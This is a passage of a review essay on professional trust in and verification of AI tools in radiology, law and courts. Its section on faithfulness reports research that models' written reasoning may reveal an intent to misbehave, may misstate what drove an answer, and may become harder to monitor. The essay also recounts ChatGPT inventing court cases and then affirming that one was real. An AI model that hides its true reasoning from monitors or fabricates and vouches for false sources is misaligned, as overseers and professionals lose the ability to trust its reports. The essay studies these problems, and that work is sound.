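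The maps may also show the evidence in the wrong place. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* (2026) warns that slight noise in a heart tracing can greatly shift a heat map without changing the prediction. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a study in which tools that used heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at finding disease on X-rays. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic and colleagues argue against requiring explanations of opaque models. They call the false impression of insight that such explanations can give "ersatz understanding".

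Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to data such as images, where a single pixel has no meaning. A doctor knows what body mass index and glucose are. If an explanation shows that the tool treated a laboratory result as harmless when she finds it worrying, she has a reason to doubt its prediction for that patient. They also see no need to choose between testing and explanation, since explanations can help developers discard a clinically implausible model before spending money on a trial.

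The two sides agree more about auditing. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an article on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to monitor systems and find their flaws. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* (2023) reports, for example, that heat maps showed many models for detecting covid-19 on X-rays relied on the wrong features, including the portable marker. An auditor who finds the marker highlighted on 400 maps out of 1,000 has reason to suspect that the model relies on it, even if some of the maps are inaccurate. A radiologist with a single such map can't tell whether the model relied on the marker or the map is wrong, though either possibility is a reason to look at the X-ray again.

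### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An explanation is faithful if it gives the reason that produced the output. A faithful explanation can reveal a bad reason, as when a heat map correctly shows that a network relied on the portable marker. An unfaithful explanation that gives a good reason is more dangerous for a radiologist. If the software responded to the marker but its explanation pointed to a shadow in the lung, it would appear to have read the film properly.

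MYCIN's explanations were faithful because it printed the rules it had applied. It is harder to know whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that the text can form part of the model's computation, as a person might work through a long sum on paper. Developers reward these models for good final answers and do not directly train how the reasoning looks. The reasoning may therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, including an intention to misbehave.

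But written reasoning can also leave out what influenced the model's answer. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) cites research by Turpin which found that such reasoning may misrepresent the real basis of a model's predictions. Suppose a model advises the surgeon to wait and mentions only the patient's glucose. She could make the glucose reading normal in a copy of the record and ask again. If the advice stayed the same, glucose probably was not decisive. If the advice changed when she altered only the name of the referring doctor, the model had relied on something it never mentioned. A busy surgeon would rarely have time for this, but a hospital could run such tests before it bought the tool.

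Researchers who oversee AI systems also depend on models' written reasoning. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws on interviews with 25 experts and examines this reasoning as one of five sources of evidence about what models are doing. In March 2026 OpenAI said it found models' reasoning generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but warned that this might not last. *Loss of Oversight* likewise examines how models may become harder to monitor, and harder to investigate when something goes wrong.

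Faithful reasoning matters most to professionals who cannot judge an answer from its stated reasons alone. If a model reads a scan and writes that the edge of a nodule looks irregular, the radiologist can check the edge, but not whether it led to the model's verdict. A lawyer can judge a legal argument on its merits, so if the cases exist and support the conclusion, it matters less how the model reached it. She would still need to search for cases on the other side, since the model may have favoured her client only because her question revealed whom she represented.

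## The view that tools must fit professional duties and standards

Some people think professionals adopt tools that let them meet the duties of their occupation and keep control of their own judgement, and resist tools that don't, even accurate ones. A lawyer, for example, may be unable to use a research tool even if it has an excellent record and she can follow its reasoning. She can't paste in a client's confidential letter if the vendor keeps whatever she types, and she can't honestly sign for the contents of documents that the tool files before she has seen them.

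On this view, professionals owe their clients more than a correct answer. Suppose a tool predicts the value of injury claims better than any lawyer in a firm, and the firm tells its lawyers to settle at the predicted figure. One client needs the money this month, while another wants a public finding that her employer lied. Even if the prediction is accurate for both, somebody still has to find out what each client wants and advise her accordingly. The lawyer, not the tool, is responsible if that advice is bad. A lawyer who resists the firm's instruction may therefore understand her job well.

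### How professions control their work

The sociologist Andrew Abbott shaped how researchers think about such resistance. In *The System of Professions* (1988), he describes professions as competitors for work. Each claims a jurisdiction, a set of problems that its members have a recognised right to handle, and defends it in law, in public opinion and in the workplace. Abbott divides professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. Inference is the reasoning that connects a diagnosis to a treatment when the connection is not obvious. If a fixed rule connects them, an employer can hand the work to cheaper staff or build the rule into a machine. Abbott's account suggests that a radiologist would readily accept software that measures a nodule but be warier of software that decides whether the patient needs a biopsy.

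In *Professionalism: The Third Logic* (2001), Eliot Freidson contrasts three ways of controlling work. Customers have control in markets, and managers have it in bureaucracies. Under professionalism, members of the occupation set the training and standards and judge one another's work. These are idealised models, and any real hospital mixes them. Freidson defends professional control because customers often can't judge specialised work, and managers may prefer it to be cheap.

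An AI tool can shift this balance without replacing anyone. If managers choose the software, set its threshold and count how often each doctor overrides it, they gain influence over decisions that only other doctors used to judge. We would then expect professionals to care about who introduced a tool and who makes the final decision, as well as its accuracy.

### Three radiology departments

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital. They watched the radiologists work for more than 500 hours over ten months, documented over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews. Three departments each had an AI tool: one for lung cancer, one for breast cancer and one for bone age (an estimate of how mature a child's skeleton is). All three tools used neural networks, had strong published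 results and did not explain their outputs. The radiologists formed their own view before opening the AI's result, which differed from theirs in most cases.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scans in thin slices, with adjustable contrast | Mammograms in two and three dimensions | One X-ray of the hand and a book of standard images |
| Workload | High | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each on average | Seven or eight a day, among 40 to 50 other diagnoses |
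| Uncertainty before seeing the AI's result | High | High | Fairly low |
| Usual response to disagreement | Investigate, and often revise | Look briefly and dismiss | Look at the same images again, and rarely revise |

Only the lung radiologists regularly used the AI's results in their final judgements. If the software circled a spot that one of them had passed over, she zoomed in and scrolled through the neighbouring slices to see whether it continued, as a blood vessel does, or stopped abruptly, as a nodule does. She could also change the contrast or look for the spot on earlier scans. One radiologist investigated three unexpected circles, accepted two and rejected the third. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "interrogation". It gave the radiologists their own reasons for a conclusion, which they could defend to a colleague, although it did not reveal how the software worked.

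The bone-age radiologists had welcomed their tool. In published tests, it agreed with specialists in over 95 per cent of cases on whether a child's bone age was normal. But it reported ages such as 11 years and 8 months, while the radiologists worked from standard images one year apart. One of them said she would have no answer if somebody asked how she knew it was 11 years and 8 months, because she had only the X-ray and the book to consult and had already consulted both.

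In this hospital, then, a tool fitted a radiologist's professional duties and standards when she could test its advice by her own methods, in the time she had, and reach a conclusion she could sign. Good published performance was not enough in two of the three departments, although a leader of the hospital's AI research believed that users would accept unexplained results if a tool performed well.

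But the study can't separate fit from usefulness. The breast radiologists complained that their software marked many harmless calcifications, so they may have learned that its marks were rarely worth investigating. Supporters of predictable performance would expect the same behaviour. Lebovitz and colleagues also lacked full information on patients' outcomes, so nobody knows whether the breast radiologists were right to dismiss the marks.

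### Sepsis Watch

Duke University's hospital introduced an opaque tool with more success. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes Sepsis Watch, which estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, every hour. Doctors disagree about how to define sepsis and do not fully understand its causes. The developers did not deliberately try to explain the model's output and concentrated on how staff would use it.

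An earlier alert system at the hospital had failed. For some high-risk patients, a warning popped up more than 100 times a day, and staff cancelled 86 per cent of the notifications. With Sepsis Watch, a nurse from the hospital's rapid response team monitors the scores on an iPad and phones the emergency physician about each high-risk patient. The physician decides whether to treat. The nurse may not diagnose or treat sepsis independently, and can move a patient to the treatment list only after speaking with the physician.

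This arrangement made a rather imprecise warning usable because the flag alerted a doctor, who then decided what to do. At the threshold for a high-risk flag, the model's positive predictive value was 20 per cent, so about four flags in five were false alarms. Few physicians would accept a system that started treatment on that basis, but a telephone call does much less harm than an unnecessary course of antibiotics.

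Doctors and nurses also helped design the tool. They chose the data and the threshold, and worked with the developers on a one-page sheet modelled on a drug label. In it, they warned staff that the model's output came without reasons, that staff should not use the model to make a diagnosis, and that nobody had tested it in intensive care. The clinical team set targets for improvement and discussed turning the system off if it missed them.

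An independently funded anthropologist studied the project through 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. The nurses had begun to read a patient's full record before calling the physician, which the designers had not planned. This prepared the nurses for the physician's questions and gave the physician clinical reasons to consider along with the score. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a model's output need not be explainable, but that clinical decisions still require explanation, and that staff must do considerable work to connect the two. They also report that staff may have trusted the model too much at first and adjusted later.

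Sendak and colleagues developed the tool they were assessing, and they had no results yet on whether it helped patients. In the team's earlier tests on the hospital's past data, the model detected more cases early than the alternatives, so its performance may have persuaded people as much as the division of labour did. Few hospitals could easily copy the project, which took significant investment to build relationships, define roles and train staff (Sendak, 2020).

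A tool can fit a hospital's routine without fitting its staff's duties. Khumalo and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 18 professionals involved in cancer care and one medical AI developer for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*. Participants thought adoption depended on clinical need and smooth integration into existing work. For diagnosis from images, they did not regard accountability or the lack of explanations as major obstacles. Some also described over-reliance and less critical review of the AI's results. For example, a radiologist might welcome software that saves her ten minutes, but use that time to read another patient's scan instead of checking the first.

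### Newsrooms and criminal courts

Managers often introduced the software in the workplaces that Angèle Christin studied. She observed three newsrooms in Paris and two in New York between 2011 and 2015, and from 2015 she gathered information on three criminal courts in the United States and one in France. Stanford News reports that in both fields she found people using algorithms differently from how managers intended (*Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice*, 2017).

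Editorial managers installed programs that counted visits to each article and the time readers spent on it, and encouraged writers to follow the figures. Writers in some newsrooms ignored the programs, and a few avoided them on principle. Courts had tools that estimated whether a defendant would reoffend or fail to appear. Supporters hoped the tools would reduce racial bias and help courts release low-risk defendants, but many judges and prosecutors did not use the scores. One former prosecutor preferred to look at "actual behaviors" and called the information fed into the tools controversial.

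The newsrooms are the clearest example of resistance to an accurate tool. A writer can accept that 40,000 people opened her article and still deny that this makes it good journalism. The courts are a less clear example, since staff also doubted that the scores were reliable, partly because companies sold some of the tools for profit. To fit in either setting, a tool had to help people meet standards they already accepted. Many of them thought the software replaced those standards with different ones, for example by using popularity in place of news value, or a statistical forecast in place of a judgement about the person in court.

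### What a lawyer must do before she signs

American lawyers have unusually detailed guidance on how their duties apply to AI. The American Bar Association, whose model rules of conduct most states base their own rules on, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, and each state enforces its own rules.

The first duty is competence, which requires a lawyer to have a reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limitations of the tool she uses. She does not have to become an expert and may draw on the expertise of others. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, compares this duty to calibration, since the lawyer's confidence in a tool should match what it can do.

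How much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. If she asks for ideas for cross-examination, she can discard the bad ones as she reads. If she asks for cases to cite in court, she must check that they exist and support her argument. The opinion also allows past testing to reduce later checking. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts need not necessarily read them all if she has already checked the summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate.

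Suppose the lawyer has 400 leases and finds no errors in 40 summaries chosen at random. She can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 7 per cent, but some 25 of the other 360 summaries could be faulty. That may be acceptable if her client wants a rough picture of its property, but not if the client is about to guarantee the rent on every lease. The opinion leaves this judgement to the lawyer. Critics, including Williams, object that courts and bar associations require such judgements without supplying the evidence to support them.

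Some professional duties concern confidentiality, supervision and fees rather than accuracy. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer needs her client's informed consent before she enters confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. Senior lawyers must set clear policies on AI and make sure that staff receive training. A lawyer who charges by the hour may bill only for the time she spends. If she takes 15 minutes to prompt a tool for a draft, she can charge for those 15 minutes and the time she spends reviewing the draft.

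New York ties the duty to verify to the lawyer's signature. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to the state's court rules (Title 22 of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations). Part 161 took effect on 1 June 2026 and covers civil and criminal cases in all the system's courts. Lawyers may use AI to prepare court papers, and Part 161 does not require them to disclose it. Under a model rule in an appendix, people who use AI for this purpose must understand the tool's capabilities and limitations, "carefully review" the paper and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material.

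Individual judges decide whether to adopt a rule imposing this duty to verify, as the New York State Bar Association (2026) explains in its notice of a seminar on Part 161, although some summaries, including LexBlog's (2026), present it as a statewide requirement. The difference matters less because an older rule, 22 NYCRR 130-1.1a, already applies to everyone who signs a court paper, including people without a lawyer, as Williams points out. By signing, they certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the paper is not frivolous. A lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing can't use the software's error as an excuse.

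New York's courts make a similar distinction for their own judges. According to Williams, an advisory committee has stated that judges may delegate drafting to AI, but not judgement. The court system also approves tools for its staff, but approval means only that a product is technologically safe, not that it suits any particular task.

Williams notes that the documents that impose these duties do not invoke trust. They regulate only what lawyers do. The duties also help a lawyer choose between products before she knows how accurate they are. She should favour one that keeps client information confidential, links each case to its source and leaves the filing to her. But a tool with all these features can still be wrong too often to be worth using.

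### Professional norms built into the AI

Developers have begun to write professional norms into the instructions they give their models. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude, a document that describes the character and conduct the company wants and that it uses in training. One test in it is for Claude to consider what an exemplary professional would do in its position, then adjust for the ways its situation differs. For instance, Claude often can't confirm who it is talking to or remember earlier conversations.

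The standards Anthropic lists for Claude would be familiar to any law firm. Claude should work carefully even if nobody will check the result, be honest about what it did and how confident it is, and stay within what people have authorised it to do. If it thinks a plan is mistaken, it should say so but respect the decision of the person in charge. When it does more specific work, it should meet the standards of that field. For example, when helping a journalist, it should handle sources as a good journalist would.

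Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, puts more emphasis on control. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This would suit a lawyer whose client has forbidden her to send certain files outside the firm, because she would rather the model left the work unfinished than found another way to send them. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

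These documents describe the developer's intentions, which correspond to purpose in Lee and See's account of trust. That is useful to professionals, but their own codes are also backed by penalties and outside scrutiny. A lawyer who lies to a court can lose her licence, and her colleagues, opponents and clients all have opportunities to catch her. A model has no licence to lose, and the developer that wrote its standards also trained it to follow them and usually knows most about whether the training worked.

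A lawyer using Claude also owes her duties to her client, who is usually not among the parties Claude takes instructions from. Those parties are Anthropic, the business that builds a product on Claude and the person using that product. Anthropic does not allow the business to turn Claude against its users, which gives the lawyer some protection from her software vendor. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider the interests of other people its work affects, such as the client, but that is weaker than the loyalty a lawyer owes.

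A professional can test whether a model behaves as its developer promises. If the developer says the model will be honest about what it did, the model should tell a lawyer when it was unable to open some of her files. Her firm could give it 40 contracts, two of them unreadable, and ask for a summary of all 40. If it reports the problem in 99 of 100 such trials, the firm has grounds to expect similar honesty on similar work, but if it sometimes invents the missing summaries, the firm should disregard the promise. The grounds for trust come from the model's record. The developer's document is useful because it identifies which behaviour to test and lets the firm hold the developer to a public commitment when the model falls short.

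### Whether norms protect clients or status

Professionals may also appeal to duty to protect their own position. Abbott's theory makes this suspicion reasonable, since a profession that competes for work has an interest in describing its rivals as unsafe. Freidson himself criticized professional self-regulation, arguing in *Profession of Medicine* (1970) that doctors did too little to control poor work by their colleagues.

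Research on police and courts gives the objection some support. Brayne and Christin found that police officers and legal professionals resented predictive algorithms because they feared deskilling and closer surveillance by managers. Both groups responded by dragging their feet and obscuring data. Brayne and Christin argue that the algorithms moved discretion, rather than removing it, to less visible parts of the organisation, where it was harder to hold anyone accountable.

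Professionals do not always use their discretion to benefit the people they are supposed to serve. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, examined how judges in four large US criminal courts used risk scores when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. In interviews, the judges described invoking the scores selectively to legitimate punitive decisions. They kept control of the judgement, as the view from professional duties recommends, but used it in a way that defendants might reasonably object to.

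Defenders of professional norms can reply that people also reject tools because they are unhelpful. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania about a tool that estimated the risk that a convicted person would reoffend. Judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and many called it useless. Pruss attributes this largely to local practice, changes that had weakened the tool and poor communication with judges, rather than to distrust or fear of automation. Resistance can also limit the damage from a flawed tool. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes how judges systematically departed from an instrument's recommendations, which reduced some of its potential harms and some of its benefits.

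A norm is better judged by what it requires when compliance goes against the professional's interests. The billing rule in Opinion 512 passes the savings from AI to clients who pay by the hour, which a rule designed to protect lawyers' incomes would hardly do. Duties can also require professionals to use a tool. Williams reports that in 2024 a New York State Bar Association task force raised the possibility of a future duty for lawyers to use AI. A radiology department that rejects accurate software should be able to name the evidence that would change its mind. It may well be thinking of its patients if it asks for a trial on bedside films, but if no result would persuade it, patients have reason to suspect that it is protecting itself.

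## The view that checking should replace trust

Some people argue that professionals should stop asking whether to trust AI and act only on output that somebody has checked. A lawyer who looks up every case her AI tool cites, for example, does not need to know how often the tool invents cases. She deletes any case she can't find, and reads the others to decide whether they support her argument. Her citations will be sound however good or bad the tool is, even if the vendor changes the model. A performance record describes other outputs, and an explanation may not give the real reason for an output, but she has checked the citations she is signing for.

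### Reliance without trust

Some philosophers go further and argue that nobody can trust an AI system at all. They build on Baier's 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust*, which separates trusting people from merely relying on them. For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's good will, and only someone who trusts can be betrayed. Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits and not on his good will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them. By that standard, a partner who checks every line of a trainee's memo relies on the trainee without trusting him.

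Ryan (2020) applies this distinction to AI in *In AI We Trust*, using three accounts of trust. Under the rational account, trusting someone means predicting that they will do something. The affective account also requires that they act out of goodwill, and the normative account also requires that they have a commitment for which others can hold them responsible. Ryan argues that AI can satisfy only the rational account, which he thinks describes reliance rather than trust. He gives the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal penalties. They can predict his behaviour, but they would hardly say they trust him.

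Hatherley (2020) reaches the same conclusion in *Limits of trust in medical AI*. A thief who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do it again, but he doesn't trust her the way a patient trusts his doctor of 15 years. An AI system has no motives, and blaming one for a missed diagnosis would make little sense. People would blame its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital.

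Other philosophers accept that AI can be trustworthy. *Beyond the algorithm* discusses the account of Simion and Kelp, who define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. They think an AI system can have obligations that come from its functions, meaning what its designers intended it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully. In their view, goodwill strengthens trustworthiness but is not essential to it. Kant's neighbours could not fairly complain, because his habits were not meant for telling the time, but a radiologist can fairly say that software built to find nodules ought to have found one it missed. Ryan and Hatherley could answer that the radiologist would say the same of a faulty thermometer and would still blame the manufacturer.

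Much of this dispute is about the word "trust". The radiologist can trust her software in Lee and See's sense, but Ryan would call the same attitude reliance. He thinks the difference matters in practice because calling a product trustworthy can divert responsibility from the people who make and use it. Even if he is right, it does not follow that professionals must check AI output. People rely on alarm clocks every night without trusting or inspecting them. The case for checking depends on how often the tools are wrong, how much harm the errors do and whether a check would catch them. Most of the evidence on these questions comes from law.

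### Invented cases in court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal case in New York, a passenger sued an airline over an injury on a flight. His lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and when the judge asked for copies, the passenger's lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had also made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had replied that it was. In 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

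The lawyers said they had not realised that ChatGPT could invent cases. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that this defence has become much weaker since 2024, because the American Bar Association and several state bodies now direct lawyers to understand the limits of such tools before using them for clients. Advocates of checking think the lawyers' beliefs about ChatGPT matter less than their failure to look up the cases. Asking ChatGPT about its own output was not an independent check, but a few minutes in a legal database would have exposed every invented case.

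Similar filings have become common. Williams reported in July 2026 that Damien Charlotin's public database of AI hallucinations in court cases listed more than 2,293 incidents. Many come from people without lawyers, but *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that prominent law firms were still filing hallucinated material in April 2026.

The count does not show that lawyers have become more careless, because incidents could multiply as AI use grows even if each user checked as carefully as before. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1 per cent in 2023 to about 18 per cent in 2026. The database also leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

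### How often the tools invent cases

Legal publishers sell research tools that search real case law before they answer, which should reduce fabrication. In May 2024 Magesh and colleagues tested leading versions of these tools, and Williams reports that between 17 and 33 per cent of answers were incorrect or unsupported. Those figures are out of date, since vendors have had more than two years to change the products, but they show that a tool made for lawyers could still need checking.

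*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) is a newer test of general-purpose models. The researchers gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT, each the default for free users in its time. They looked up the resulting citations, over 8,000 in total, in two legal databases. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist, or if its name and reference belonged to different cases.

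Early GPT-3.5 models fabricated around 25 per cent of their citations. The best release of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, fabricated 1.23 per cent, but GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.57 per cent. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22 per cent chance of containing at least one fabrication at that GPT-4o release's rate, and 74 per cent at GPT-5.1's. Errors probably cluster in certain briefs, which would make both chances smaller, but the rates also exclude real cases that a model misdescribed.

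The comparison ends with GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, so the 6.57 per cent rate may not hold for current models. Liu and colleagues also tested a later model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but they used it to check citations, not to write briefs. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) examined leading models on Indian contract law and found that high-confidence errors reached 31.7 per cent and that the models had particular trouble with recent changes to statutes. That study measured wrong answers about the law, not invented citations.

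Better models may not reduce the work of checking by much. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document and used less familiar cases. Courts had cited the typical case from GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for the typical case from a GPT-4o model. An obscure case may suit the client's facts better, but a lawyer is less likely to recognise it, and free databases are less likely to include it.

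### Duties without error rates

Under Opinion 512, lawyers should match their checking to the tool and the task. Williams argues that they can't do this properly without knowing how often a tool fails at that task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Invented cases may be common but easy to find, while a subtle misreading may be rare, hard to find and serious enough to defeat the argument. Researchers have measured the failure rates of particular products at particular times. According to Williams, they have not graded the severity of the failures or measured how easily people detect them, and the New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent benchmarks are not available.

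Williams thinks legal institutions have used procedure to make up for missing evidence about error rates. They require training, written policies, pilot projects and human review, all of which are easy to document, and they advise lawyers to consult specialists who have no better evidence. Legal aid organisations, which have little money for research, are advised to establish their own error rates. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in a federal court in Mississippi, a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output. Williams observes that the policy did not specify how much verification the tool and task needed. The example is not conclusive, because a lawyer who ignores an instruction to check might also ignore a table of error rates.

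Courts have better evidence for software that sorts documents before a trial. If a company has 100,000 emails, lawyers can read a random sample of those the software rejected and estimate how many relevant ones it missed. Courts have accepted this method for more than a decade. Williams explains that it works because the set of documents is fixed and people can establish the right answer for a sample at a reasonable cost. A newly written brief is not part of such a set, and one invented case in it may be enough to bring a penalty, even if the tool is accurate on average.

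Reviewing a brief also can't reveal everything that is wrong with it. Williams distinguishes errors of commission, such as a false quotation, from errors of omission, such as a missing precedent. A brief might cite only real cases and describe each one accurately, but leave out an appeal decision that binds the court. A lawyer could check every sentence and find no fault. To discover the missing decision, she would have to research the question herself, which is the work she had given to the tool. Williams reports that a New York judge has identified the neglect of binding appellate decisions as a major problem in AI-generated filings. A short search on the central question would catch some omissions, but she couldn't be sure of catching them all.

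### The verification-value paradox

Checking also takes time, and professionals usually use the tool to save time. Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that as AI makes legal work more efficient, the need to verify its output by hand grows correspondingly, so its net value to lawyers is often negligible. Net value here means the time and money the tool saves, minus the time and money spent on verification.

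Suppose an AI draft saves a lawyer 60 minutes but contains 20 citations. If each takes 4 minutes to check, she spends 80 minutes checking and would have been quicker without the tool. If citation-checking software clears 15 of them, and the five harder ones that remain take 8 minutes each, she spends 40 minutes checking.

| | Lawyer checks all 20 | Software clears 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the draft | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
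| Time spent checking | 20 × 4 = 80 minutes | 5 × 8 = 40 minutes |
| Net result | 20 minutes lost | 20 minutes gained |

The answer depends on how much time AI saves and how much time checking takes, and neither side has measured these. *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (Yuvaraj, 2025) calls the paradox a hypothesis. LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* supports it with an example in which AI does ten hours of research and a lawyer might then spend eight hours or more checking 25 citations. This estimate of about 19 minutes or more per citation is a guess.

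A practising lawyer objects in Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that Yuvaraj has no studies of how lawyers spend their time, and that lawyers already verify memos from junior colleagues and reports from experts. If the 60 minutes saved were all writing time, and the lawyer would have spent 50 minutes reading the same cases for a brief of her own, only 30 of the 80 minutes spent checking are extra, and she still saves 30 minutes. A reader of the article replied that invented cases create a new kind of work, because a lawyer can spend a long time looking for something that does not exist. The paradox applies less to tasks where errors do little harm or are easy to spot, such as suggesting questions for a witness.

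### Whether checking can stand alone

The lawyer in the second column of the table saved 20 minutes because she accepted the checking software's results for 15 citations. For those citations, she was relying on the checker instead of the drafting tool. Liu and colleagues tested such checkers by planting errors in excerpts from real briefs. GPT-5, with access to legal databases and web search, found 84.4 per cent of the errors, but only 40.8 per cent of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's coding agent, was right about 76.1 per cent of the passages it flagged but found only 62.8 per cent of the errors. A lawyer needs figures like these before she can decide which citations to leave to the software.

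Someone who checks everything by hand still relies on other sources, such as the database where she looks up each case. That reliance is easier to justify than reliance on an AI, since a legal database has a long record and its publisher did not generate the case to answer her question. But gaps in a database can mislead a checker. Liu and colleagues found that one weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged 65.9 per cent of genuine citations that were missing from a free database, apparently because it treated their absence as evidence of fabrication.

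Most professionals can't check everything. Williams lists what a lawyer can do when verification takes a lot of work: decline the task, work without the tool, use it only for parts she can verify, verify everything, or verify what she can and accept the remaining risk. To choose sensibly, she needs some idea of where the tool fails. Similarly, a radiologist with time to check only 20 films does best if she knows that the errors are on bedside films.

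People seem to check a tool according to what they believe about it, whether or not they have good evidence for that belief. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* includes a survey of 380 Indian law students, in which those who had come across fabricated citations said they verified more often. A student who has not yet come across one may therefore check too little, and an instruction to "always verify" does not correct that miscalibration.

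Some outputs are hard to check independently. A radiologist can't look inside a patient's chest to confirm a nodule the way a lawyer can read a cited case. She can order a CT scan, which has its own drawbacks, or look at the X-ray again, but her second look may be less accurate than the software. If the software is right on 95 X-rays in 100 and she is right on 90, following her own reading whenever they disagree will leave her with 90 correct reports, the same as without the software. Hatherley cites the argument that doctors should align their verdicts with a source they know is more accurate than they are. Checking improves on such a tool only if it brings in evidence the tool lacked, such as an earlier scan, or if the radiologist can tell which disagreements she is likely to be right about.

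Deciding what to check requires knowing where a tool is reliable, and checking can supply that knowledge. A firm that adopts a new research tool could check every citation in its first 50 memos and record the results. If 12 of 1,000 citations were fabricated, all of them to unpublished decisions, the firm could keep checking every unpublished decision and only a sample of the rest. It would then be relying on predictable performance for most citations, and would have to start again when the vendor changed the model. The firm would still not know how many precedents the tool had missed unless some of its lawyers had researched the same questions without it.

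## Whether trust decides which AI tools professionals adopt

A firm can record a research tool's errors only after somebody has decided to use the tool, and that decision may not depend on trust. Surveys now find doctors and programmers using AI tools that they say they trust only partly or not at all. The main theories of technology adoption did not originally include trust as a factor.

### What adoption theories predict

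The technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis introduced in the late 1980s, predicts adoption from two beliefs. Usefulness is how far a person believes a system would improve her performance at work, and ease of use is how little effort she expects it to take. These beliefs shape her intention to use the system, which leads to use. Ease of use also makes a system seem more useful. On this model, a doctor might adopt software that drafts discharge letters because it saves her an hour a day, even if she corrects every letter.

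In a 1989 paper, Davis tested his questionnaire on 152 users of four computer programs. Usefulness correlated at 0.63 with the use people reported in one study, and at 0.85 with the future use they predicted in another. The figures for ease of use were 0.45 and 0.59. Davis didn't observe anyone's use directly.

In 2003, Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues combined this model with seven others to form the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, or UTAUT. It keeps two beliefs similar to Davis's and adds two factors, social influence and facilitating conditions. Social influence is whether people who matter to the user think she should use the system. Facilitating conditions, such as training, technical support and compatible equipment, affect use directly. In the original data, social influence mattered mainly where employers required people to use the system.

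Gefen, Karahanna and Straub added trust as a factor in a 2003 study of online shoppers. They found that trust in a seller increased people's intention to buy, partly by making the seller's website seem more useful. If trust works the same way for AI tools, a lawyer who distrusts a research tool will find it less useful because she has to check more of its output.

Researchers usually test these models by asking people to rate statements about usefulness, trust and intention on a single questionnaire, then estimating how strongly each rating predicts the others. A coefficient of 0.4 from trust to intention means someone one standard deviation higher in trust tends to be 0.4 standard deviations higher in intention, when other factors are equal. The coefficient doesn't show that trust came first. A doctor who already uses a tool every day may report trusting it because she would feel foolish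 saying otherwise, and an enthusiast may give everything a high rating.

People also do not always do what they intend. Webb and Sheeran (2006) reviewed 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions about subjects such as health. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by only 0.36. The gap could be larger for professionals, because their employers can block or require a tool.

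### Aversion and appreciation

Experiments can measure what people choose. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 laboratory participants and online workers, not professionals. In the first, participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done relative to their classmates. Some first practised on 15 applicants and saw how accurate their own predictions were. Others saw how accurate a statistical model's predictions were, saw both, or had no practice. All participants then chose whether their pay would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more applicants.

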